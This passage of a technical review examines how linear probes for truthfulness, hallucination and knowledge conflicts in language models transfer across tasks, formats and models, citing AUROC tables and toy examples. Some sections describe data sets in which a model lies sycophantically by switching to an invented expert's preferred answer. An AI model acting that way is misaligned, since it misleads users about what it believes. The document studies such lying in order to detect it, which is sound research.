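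A threshold shift is a milder problem. Suppose true answers in a task D average (4, 0) and false ones (2, 0), so both averages are 3 higher in the first entry than in task A. With its old threshold of 0, the probe from task A classifies 99% of the answers as true, with 51% accuracy. Its AUROC is still 0.92, and moving the threshold to 3 brings accuracy back to 84%. In task B, no threshold would help. A study that reports only accuracy on new data can't distinguish these two failures.

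### Seven tasks and their directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that most real tasks are related like A and B. They had Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from seven data sets covering general knowledge (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), comprehension of a supplied passage (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). A language model graded the answers. For each data set, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict the grades from the hidden state at the end of the answer, then tested it on all seven.

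In the seven-by-seven grid of AUROCs, probes trained on any of the three general-knowledge sets also worked on the other two. Probes did not transfer well to or from the biology and mathematics sets, and AUROC dropped substantially for most pairs of tasks. Probes at 75% of the model's depth gave similar results to those at the last layer.

The cosine similarity between two probes' weights was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. Calling these pairs "orthogonal" is an overstatement, since two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using an L1 penalty that sets most weights to zero. These did about as well as the original probes on their own tasks, but most pairs shared less than 15% of the entries they used, compared with over 30% for TriviaQA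 and Natural Questions. But when two entries carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep just one of them, partly by chance. The low overlap is therefore weaker evidence of separate signals than the probes' failure to transfer.

In a better test, Azizian and colleagues tried to rebuild each task's probe as a weighted sum of the probes for the other six tasks. They chose the weights using labels from the target task, but the rebuilt probe still performed worse than the task's own probe. Some of the information the task's own probe used must therefore lie outside the directions of the other six.

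A single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than a separate probe for each task, and so did a probe made by adding up the seven separate probes' weights. These small losses don't fit the simplest version of this picture, since adding up seven equally strong, unrelated directions in the toy example would lower AUROC from 0.92 to 0.70. The real loss was probably smaller because a task's hidden states vary little along the other tasks' directions, so those directions add little noise.

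### What the RAGTruth detectors had learned

A detector can also fail on new data because it never detected hallucination. Dubanowska and colleagues found that this is easy to miss with RAGTruth, a data set that mixes answering questions, summarising news, and describing businesses from data in JSON, a structured text format. Annotators found unsupported text in 52% of Llama-2-7B's answers, 46% of its summaries and 86% of its business descriptions.

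A rule that flags every business description and nothing else therefore has an AUROC of 0.712. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.704. ReDeEP, a detector that compares the model's attention to the passage with how much its MLP blocks change the hidden state, scored 0.733. When Dubanowska and colleagues scored the tasks separately, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.636 for questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for business descriptions. A linear probe they trained identified the business descriptions perfectly from the hidden state, so any probe could use this shortcut.

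They then compared simple classifiers with these methods, both on familiar data and after a move from RAGTruth to SQuAD. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2-7B:

| Detector | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained and tested on SQuAD | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.711 | 0.668 | 0.485 |
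| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.749 | Not reported | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

Logistic regression did at least as well as the more elaborate methods on data similar to their training data, although no method was best on every task and model. Every detector trained on RAGTruth performed close to chance on SQuAD. ReDeEP didn't work on SQuAD even without transfer, so its poor result there isn't a failure of transfer.

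The other near-chance figures are also hard to interpret. For logistic regression and the random forest, many of the reported AUROCs are identical to the reported recall. This happens when AUROC is computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, which makes it equal to balanced accuracy. A threshold shift could then produce 0.5 even if the probe still ranked the answers well. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was also near chance, and its figures don't have this pattern. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on a single RAGTruth task, it scored only 0.53 to 0.58 on that same task, so it had learned little that could transfer. The study is strong evidence that pooled RAGTruth scores are misleading, but weaker evidence that a good probe for one task would fail on another.

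### Five kinds of truth, and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, got much better transfer. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They trained a logistic regression probe on each kind, using Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states at layer 33, averaged over the statement. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and also worked on the other four. The probe trained on definitional statements, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical ones.

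The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two further data sets. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered a science question on its own. It then received the question again with a biography of an invented expert who preferred a particular answer. Switching to the expert's answer counted as a lie. In the honest cases, the expert preferred the model's first answer.

For the expectation-inverted set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so a true statement went against the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe that detected literal falsehood would rank these cases backwards and score near 0, while one that detected a breach of expectations would score near 1. The truth probes' scores were not close to either value. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it ranked them partly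 backwards.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it worked on held-out examples from each of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the single-domain probes had failed to find it. But a probe can pass this test without such a direction. In the toy example, the weights (1, 1) work on both tasks, although A and B have no truth signal in common. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared signal, because those probes were tested on kinds of truth that were not in their training data.

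They also propose a better measure of how similar two probes are. The Mahalanobis cosine takes into account how the hidden states vary in the test data, using their covariance matrix Σ:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

The probes w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the first entry has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' Mahalanobis cosine is 0.83. It is high because the probes differ only in their weight on the second entry, which hardly varies.

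The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which accounted for 35% in the study by Azizian and colleagues. The close fit is partly expected, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the new task works well, another probe that gives nearly the same scores must also work well. Computing the measure requires a probe trained on the new task, so it can explain a failure to transfer but can't predict one without labels.

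### How general and specific directions can coexist

The spectrum hypothesis is that a model has truth directions with many degrees of generality. A larger example shows how this could produce both sets of results. The first entry of the hidden state carries a weak truth signal in every task, and each task also has its own entry with a signal twice as strong. In task A, true answers average (0.5, 1, 0) and false ones average (−0.5, −1, 0). In task B, they average (0.5, 0, 1) and (−0.5, 0, −1). The noise is the same as before.

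A probe trained on A gives most of its weight to A's own entry. It has an AUROC of 0.94 on A but only 0.62 on B, although a direction that works on both exists. Training on more tasks spreads the specific weights thinly while the shared entry keeps its full weight, so performance on an unseen task improves:

| Number of training tasks | AUROC on an unseen task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
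| 40 | 0.75 |
| Shared entry alone | 0.76 |

If there were no shared entry, the last column would be 0.50 throughout.

Ying and colleagues looked for both general and domain-specific directions in Llama. They trained a probe on all the domains, deleted its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first probe classified between 85% and 100% of the examples correctly, depending on the domain. After removing these general directions and others that only some domains shared, they could still train an accurate probe for each domain, but it performed near chance on the others.

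In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along most domain-specific directions slightly raised the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones, by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. This suggests that the general direction may be a combination of domain-specific directions and not a signal that the model uses. Ying and colleagues also raise this possibility, which would make general directions useful for monitoring but not for control.

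The hypothesis can fit almost any pattern of transfer unless it specifies which tasks share a direction. The two main studies differ in ways that could matter. Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth, all using short statements supplied to the models. Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers to tasks that differed in format and in the kind of thinking required.

### Changes of format and difficulty

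Training probes on supplied statements doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) started with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and changed one thing at a time, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on these statements classified new ones almost perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 they had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". These probes had probably learned whether the city and the country belong together, and negation reverses what that implies about truth. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Choosing a layer only by its score on familiar data could therefore produce a probe that detects something other than truth.

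Probes also transferred poorly to statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Wording mattered too, as asking "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement made the probe's direction almost orthogonal to the one learned without the question.

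*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a similar reversal in published probes from Marks and Tegmark. Their probe for Llama-2-13B, trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, was right only 7% of the time. A classifier that saw only the wording was right 0% of the time, so the Llama-2-13B probe behaved much as if it had learned the wording. The probe for Llama-2-70B was right 55% of the time.

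Changing the topic while keeping the format is a much easier test. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained to detect lies by Qwen2.5-1.5B on one topic (geography, science or history) reached an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two. The paper warns that the probes may have learned the surface structure that the three datasets share.

### Training on several data sets

Cho and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for mixed training data. They trained a probe on TruthfulQA and tested it on three other sets: SciQ (science), CommonsenseQA and FEVER. Then, for each of these in turn, they trained on several data sets but left out the one used for testing. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the three test sets in the last two columns:

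| Model | TruthfulQA itself | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |

Variety in the training data may not explain the whole gain. TruthfulQA consists of popular misconceptions, while SciQ and CommonsenseQA both come from multiple-choice questions and may be more alike, so a probe trained on SciQ alone might also do well on CommonsenseQA. Comparing the mixture with the best single training set would show how much mixing adds.

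Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of these averages. The TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on this dataset, although new probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues attribute this gap to the cosine of only 0.08 between the two probe directions. But unrelated directions should give an AUROC near 0.5, not 0.18, so here too the ordinary cosine seems to miss what determines how well a probe transfers.

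Those answers were all supplied to the models, and probes trained on a mixture of datasets have done worse on answers that models generated themselves. Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, and AUROC dropped substantially whichever task they held out. Replacing the linear probe with 16 small neural networks and another network to choose between them didn't help. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of their three datasets and tested on the third, and neither the linear probe nor their prompt-embedding method transferred reliably.

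Six tasks may be too few. Ying and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on more than 40 data sets transferred robustly, while probes trained on one lost about 25% of their accuracy on others. The toy example also implies a slow improvement of this kind if a shared signal exists.

### Narrower targets and better labels

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend replacing the broad label "hallucination" with labels for specific, clearly defined failures, and marking the faulty spans. They tested neither suggestion.

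*HACK* (2025) offers some support for narrower definitions. It studies hallucinations that occur even though the model knows the right answer. Probes for this type lost less than 5% when tested with a different kind of prompt. The main result used only Llama-3.1-8B and questions from TriviaQA, so it doesn't show whether the probes transfer to questions from other datasets. The AttriWiki probe, which has the narrow task of identifying an answer's source, also transferred well, though a simple text search could have done about as well.

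The best evidence that span labels help comes from Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for invented entities, which did as well on unfamiliar medical questions as on LongFact. But its training data had a narrow target and were unusually large, as well as being labeled by span. Nobody has separated these three advantages by training a probe on the same answers with one label per answer.

Researchers can also design labels so that probes can't rely on shortcuts. Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's own answers and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones were followed by the right word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word predicted the label by itself. When trained only on TriviaQA, these probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. They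 beat ordinary correctness probes in five of six comparisons, although the ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA for two of the three models.

The method doesn't remove shortcuts completely. If wrong answers tend to be long, a nonlinear probe can learn that "False" is correct after a long answer and "True" after a short one. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their MLP may be doing something like this. The two kinds of probe also used different token positions, which may explain some of the difference.

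In another of their experiments, keeping only 64 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's hidden states preserved 85% of the probe's above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. Testing only on TriviaQA would therefore not show how much this compression reduced transfer.

### Recalibrating on the new data

Correcting the threshold sometimes needs no labels. In task D, subtracting the new data's average from every hidden state moves the classes back to 1 and −1. This requires both data sets to have similar shares of true answers. If 90% of the answers in task D were true, the average would be 3.8 instead of 3, and the centred probe would reject 42% of the true answers.

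Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, used a more thorough correction when they moved detectors between English and Arabic. They rescaled each feature separately in each language so that it had the same distribution in both. For all six models, the transferred detectors still performed worse than detectors trained in the target language, as one would expect if the directions also differed.

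Researchers who have labels can choose a new threshold directly, as Azaria and Mitchell did for sentences generated by OPT. Accuracy improved modestly, because a new threshold can't improve how well a probe ranks the sentences.

A cautious threshold can also limit the damage when no labels from the new task are available. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a task it had not seen. They used conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from labeled calibration examples, and a stricter variant designed for moving between tasks:

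| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile of tasks | Correct answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, multi-task | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Only the strictest version stayed under the limit at the 80th percentile, and it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers.

A small labeled sample from the new task can show whether a probe's direction is useless or is still good but has a bad threshold. With 50 true and 50 false answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish the two cases. If the direction is useless, the same labels can be used to start training a new probe. On TruthfulQA with GPT-2, Cho and colleagues compared each hidden state with the average hidden states for correct and incorrect answers, and reached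 an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labels and 0.76 with 100.

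## Refitting a probe for another model or setting

A probe's direction can become useless on new data, and it almost always is useless on a new model. Each of the probe's weights applies to a particular entry of one model's hidden state, and another model's hidden state often has a different number of entries. Qwen3-4B has 2,560, Gemma-4-12B has 3,840 and Llama-3-8B has 4,096. When the sizes match, the copied probe runs without an error, but its scores are meaningless because each model starts training from its own random weights, so entry 17 in one model doesn't correspond to entry 17 in another.

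A probe with weights (2, −1) gives the activation (1, 0.5) a score of 1.5. If a second model encodes exactly the same information with its axes rotated by 90 degrees, the activation becomes (−0.5, 1), and the copied weights give it a score of −2. Rotating the weights by the same angle changes them to (1, 2) and restores the score of 1.5.

In *CHORD*, classifiers trained on one model's hidden states detected another model's hallucinations at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 across five pairs of models. Probes probably transfer better between versions of the same base model, since Minder and colleagues found a direction that controlled a model's choice of source both with and without fine-tuning.

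### Mapping one model onto another

If the axes differ mainly by a rotation, it should be possible to estimate the rotation and turn the probe with it. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, did this for all 30 ordered pairs of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They ran both models of a pair on the same 600 unlabeled sentences and subtracted each model's average hidden state. With the old model's states as the rows of A and the new model's as the rows of B, the best rotation R comes from a singular value decomposition:

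BᵀA = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ, w_new = R w_old

This method, called orthogonal Procrustes, also works when the widths differ. The table gives AUROCs for probes based on the difference between the two class averages:

| Property to detect | Probe trained on the new model | Mapped probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe request (XSTest) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Difficulty of a maths problem (MATH-500) | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| False statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
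| Model will change its answer to agree with the user | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The first three labels are the same for every model, but the last depends on what the new model does. Two models often respond differently to the same prompt, and their labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For logistic regression, the drop on this task was larger, from 0.82 to 0.62.

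Conflict labels also depend on the model, because models learn different answers in training. Alpman and Altun did not test conflict probes, but it would be informative to test a mapped probe on questions where the two models learned different answers. If the probe kept its full score on those questions, it would probably be detecting the content of the passage rather than a conflict with the learned answer.

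Alpman and Altun also fitted more flexible maps, which predict the old model's hidden states from the new model's so that the old probe can be applied to them. These predictions were closer than a rotation's, but the probe worked less well on them. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, shrinks directions that vary little in ordinary text, and part of a probe's signal can lie in those directions, whereas a rotation leaves all lengths unchanged. The probe that scored higher on its own model also scored slightly lower after mapping. On TruthfulQA, a discriminant that made some use of the covariance went from 0.93 to 0.81, while the plain difference between averages went from 0.87 to 0.82.

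A mapped probe did only about as well as a new probe trained on a small number of labeled examples, at most 4 for XSTest, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also supports retraining. Probes moved from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one worked reasonably well except on code and language data, where retraining them on the same features restored their performance.

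Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, mapped a probe for the models' own errors. Six vision-language models answered the same questions about images, and the probe had to mark each hallucinated word. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers supplied labels. To fit each map, LLaVA read another model's answers, and ridge regression learned to predict LLaVA's hidden state at each word from the other model's. The table compares F1 scores, in percent:

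| Model | Similar probe trained on the model's own labels | LLaVA's probe, mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| InternVL2-4B | 58.0 | 55.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 53.1 | 47.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.1 | 42.1 |

The probe mostly still worked, even though these labels concern the models' own mistakes. Unlike the probe in the sycophancy task, this one reads an answer that is already written. Whether the word "red" contradicts the image depends only on the image, the question and the answer, which both models can process. The large loss for GLM may be partly due to the threshold. Its mapped probe had an AUROC of 0.90, close to the others, but Shi and colleagues kept LLaVA's threshold, and 15.6% of LLaVA's words were hallucinated, compared with 6.4% of GLM's.

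When *HALMES* (2026) moved its vision-language detector between two architectures, AUROC fell from above 0.90 to 0.80 in one direction and 0.86 in the other. The threshold also produced false alarms on about a third of the correct segments in both directions.

*CHORD* avoids mapping by training on several models at once. It divides the hidden states into blocks and gives its classifier the relations between them, such as their distances, across layers and tokens. Rotating the axes does not change the distances between whole hidden states, which may be why relations carry over better than raw values. Trained on two model families and tested on a third, it had an average AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83 on six Llama and Qwen models. This is well above a copied probe's score, but the method needs labeled answers from several models for training.

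### Moving a conflict probe from Llama-3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B

Qwen3.5-9B, a newer open-weight model from Alibaba, happens to have the same number of layers as Llama-3-8B (32) and the same width (4,096). Llama's conflict probe would therefore run on it unchanged and produce plausible-looking numbers. Refitting it properly takes eight steps:

1. Put the prompts into Qwen's chat template. The template adds markers around each turn, and the probe will read the last of them, so the format must be identical for both classes. Alpman and Altun also switched off the models' reasoning mode and, for two models, fixed the date in the prompt.
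2. Ask every question closed-book again, in several wordings, and keep those with a stable answer. The labels depend on what this model remembers. (For a tool-use probe, this step would measure the new model's habitual tool names.)
3. Grade these answers again. A matching rule that suited Llama's short answers may fail on full sentences, so check about a hundred by hand and put refusals in a separate class.
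4. Build agreeing and conflicting passages around Qwen's answers.
5. Record the hidden state after every layer at the last prompt token, and confirm that the software is storing the intended vector.
6. Choose the layer on validation questions, since the best one may have moved and picking it on test data inflates the score.
7. Fit a new logistic regression, with new standardisation, penalty and threshold, because the scale of the activations has changed too.
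8. Rerun the controls. A shortcut that was absent from Llama's data can appear in Qwen's.

An example's label can reverse if the new model's answers differ from the old one's. If Llama's stored answer for the producer of *The Cardinal* is Martin Ransohoff and Qwen's is Otto Preminger, a passage naming Preminger conflicts with Llama's memory but agrees with Qwen's. Stored answers vary a good deal even between models of similar size. When Brink and colleagues gave three models the same kind of memory test, the ratio of memory examples to text examples was about 5 to 3 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B. They note that each model needs a new classifier, and that training a model further may require new data as well.

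Suppose Qwen gives stable answers to 2,400 of the NQ-Swap questions, 1,600 right and 800 wrong. Using all the wrong answers and 800 of the right ones gives a balanced design:

| Qwen's memory | Original passage | Edited passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right (800 questions) | No conflict | Conflict, because the edit inserts another entity |
| Wrong (800 questions) | Conflict | No conflict, because the edit inserts Qwen's wrong answer |

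This makes 3,200 prompts, and neither the question nor the presence of an edit predicts the label on its own. The data is split by question, with 960 questions for training, 320 for choosing the layer and penalty, and 320 for the final test, so both prompts for a question stay in the same part. The hidden states take up less than 1 GB at 16 bits per entry.

Recording the right activations requires knowing how the layers work. Qwen3.5-9B mixes ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running summary of earlier tokens instead of looking back at each one. An "attention output" therefore means different things at different depths, and the hidden state is the safer choice. Falcon-7B, the model behind the hallucination probe that Laraspata and colleagues rebuilt, runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel:

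h_new = h + Attention(LN(h)) + MLP(LN(h))

Here the MLP can't use the attention output from the same layer, so a signal from the passage may reach the MLP output one layer later than in Llama. A simple check for either design is to add the recorded block outputs to the incoming hidden state. If the sum differs from the outgoing hidden state by more than rounding error, the software is storing the wrong vectors.

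Relative depth gives a starting point for choosing the layer, but the peak can be at a different relative depth in another model. Llama-3-8B's conflict signal peaked at layers 13 to 14 of 32, which corresponds to layers 11 to 12 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 20 to 21 of the 48 in Gemma-4-12B. Brink and colleagues' source probe gave the most weight to layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, halfway through. The same fraction would give layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B, but the peak there was at layer 21. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, like Llama-3.1-8B, and its peak was at layer 19. For Qwen3.5-9B, it makes sense to fit a probe at every layer, which takes little compute once the activations are stored.

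The final test should report accuracy separately for each of the four cells of the design, because a probe that only detects edits will fail where Qwen's memory is wrong. Text-only classifiers also need to be rerun, because the wording that goes with each label depends on what the model knows. Brink and colleagues reran theirs for each of the three models.

Only the hand check requires human labels, so mapping is of little use for a conflict probe. It is more useful for error probes, whose labels require reference answers or a judge.

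### Conflicts among vision, text and memory

A model that also processes images has a third source of knowledge. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, from February 2026, studies the three pairs separately:

- Vision against text: the prompt describes the image wrongly.
- Vision against memory: the image shows something that defies common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand.
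- Text against memory: the prompt suggests false answers to a TruthfulQA question.

Two models with 7 billion parameters and one with 11 billion generated about 7,500 chains of reasoning on such inputs. GPT-5 divided each chain into short claims and labeled each one as supported or as one of the three conflicts. Human checkers agreed well with one another on a tenth of the data (kappa 0.87).

The probe reads the hidden state h at every generated token and gives a probability to each of four classes, the three conflicts and "no conflict":

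p = softmax(Wh + b)

Only 4% to 7% of tokens belonged to a conflict, depending on the model, so a probe could do well by always predicting "no conflict". The training loss therefore multiplies each token's loss by a weight for its class z:

w_z = N / (n_z + 100)

N is the number of training tokens and n_z the number in class z. The paper gives approximate weights of 1 for no conflict, 8 for vision against memory, 12 for text against memory and 10 for vision against text. If the three conflict types were equally common, the formula and the reported token shares would make each conflict weight roughly 40 to 70 times the no-conflict weight, so anyone reusing this design should compute the weights from their own data.

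The table shows the linear probe's AUROC for separating each class from the rest, as a range over the three models:

| Class | Every token scored separately | Highest score in each labeled span |
|---|---|---|
| Vision against memory | 0.863–0.906 | 0.934–0.959 |
| Text against memory | 0.920–0.969 | 0.984–0.986 |
| Vision against text | 0.945–0.949 | 0.972–0.988 |
| No conflict | 0.817–0.887 | 0.932–0.950 |

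An MLP probe was no better overall. The left-hand column is closer to real use, because the right-hand one requires someone to have marked the spans already. Even the left-hand results look better than they would in practice. In the paper's breakdown of errors, the probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and flagged 11.3% of the others. At those rates, if 5% of tokens belonged to a conflict, about four in five flagged tokens would be false alarms.

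The results also don't show what the probe detects. Each kind of conflict came from a different data set with its own prompt format, so a probe could use the format to tell the kinds apart. The format wouldn't help it separate conflict tokens from other tokens in the same response, but the labels for that comparison are closer to error labels. For example, GPT-5 marked a claim as a text–memory conflict if the claim accepted a false suggestion in the prompt. If the model noticed the falsehood and rejected it, GPT-5 would mark the claim as supported. The probe is therefore closer to a hallucination detector that also identifies the cause than to Zhao and colleagues' conflict probe.

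Relative depth was again a poor guide. The study used layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models and layer 39 of 40 in the larger one. (Its summary gives the latter as 78% of the depth, but it is 98%.)

### Which token to read in a chain of reasoning

A probe at the last prompt token runs before the reasoning starts, so it can't detect anything the model works out later. The multimodal results suggest that moving the probe to another fixed position wouldn't be enough, because the reasoning chains contained 4.5 to 7.8 conflict spans on average. Within a span, the signal was concentrated in a few tokens, which is why taking the highest score helped. The evidence better supports scoring every token and combining the scores than probing a single position.

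Combining them can produce more false alarms in longer responses. In the 11-billion-parameter model, chains averaged 239 tokens for text–memory conflicts and 1,769 for vision–text conflicts. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21% of the shorter chains would contain at least one, compared with 83% of the longer ones. The threshold should therefore be set on whole responses of similar length.

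The choice also depends on what the warning is for. A model's reasoning may include "Robert the Bruce" and then discard that name before the model answers "William Wallace". A probe on every token might flag the discarded name even though the answer is right. The token that ends the reasoning and the answer tokens are more natural positions for judging the final answer, because activations there can carry information from the whole chain. The multimodal study did not compare these positions, and Alpman and Altun's mapping results come from models with reasoning switched off.

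### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models have no first generated token in the usual sense. They start with a blank answer and fill it in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. Each position can also use information from later ones, so the activations at the last prompt token no longer reflect the question alone.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) instead used the history of how LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B filled in their answers. A logistic regression predicted whether an answer was wrong from when its tokens became fixed, how confident the model was beforehand, and how much its confidence changed at that moment. The regression didn't use hidden states, so it is a substitute for a probe. Anyone fitting a hidden-state probe to these models would need to choose a filling-in step as well as a layer and token.

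They sampled three answers to each question from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, and counted a question as hallucinated if all three were wrong. They separated errors that the model repeated in at least two answers from errors that varied. Repeated errors were harder to detect from the history of a single answer. For LLaDA, the AUROC was 0.09 to 0.12 lower for repeated errors than for varying ones on all three data sets. For Dream, it was also lower for repeated errors, but with 200 questions per data set, only the difference on PopQA was statistically significant.

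The history still detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79. Disagreement among the three answers scored only 0.34 to 0.52, partly because repeated errors are defined by agreement among the answers. LLaDA's average confidence did no better than chance.

The models also differed in which errors they repeated. On 181 of the 347 questions that both got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's varied. The reverse happened on only 17. So even the kind of error, repeated or varying, has to be measured again for each model.

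### What each option requires

| Method | Access to the answering model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe | Activations | Labels for this model |
| Mapped probe | Activations | The old model, its probe and a few hundred shared texts |
| *CHORD* | Activations | Labeled answers from several other models |
| Entropy or perplexity | Token probabilities | A threshold |
| Agreement between samples | Several answers to each question | A way to compare meanings |
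| Answers with and without the passage | Two answers | A judge to compare them |
| Observer probe | The finished text | An open model and labeled texts |
| Fine-tuned detector | The finished text | An open model, labeled texts and more compute |

The last five rows list the options for closed models, though not all closed models provide token probabilities. In *CHORD*'s tests on the Llama and Qwen models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72, and perplexity had 0.64 to 0.67. Asking the models for their confidence gave only 0.52 to 0.55.

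Sampling is poor at detecting repeated errors, and this weakness matters more than these averages suggest. Darshan and colleagues also tested two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found repeated errors on 59% to 77% of the questions the models got wrong. Disagreement between answers detected these errors with an AUROC of only 0.40 to 0.55. Measures based on the wording or meaning of the full responses avoid most of the circularity, but they still did worse on repeated errors in every test.

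Reading the finished text avoids this dependence on disagreement. Like Obeso and colleagues, Mrykhin and Malykh found that larger observer models detect errors better. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8, to mark hallucinated words in other models' answers. On answers from Qwen3.5-4B, which supplied no training labels, its F1 was 64.5%, compared with 47.8% for the mapped probe. On answers from the five other models, its F1 averaged 70.1%, while probes trained separately for each model averaged at most 57.8%.

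GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 65.8% on Qwen3.5-4B's answers, slightly better than the fine-tuned model. But it was one of the two models that had labeled the data, which probably gave it an advantage. Both detectors require running a second, much larger model on every answer.
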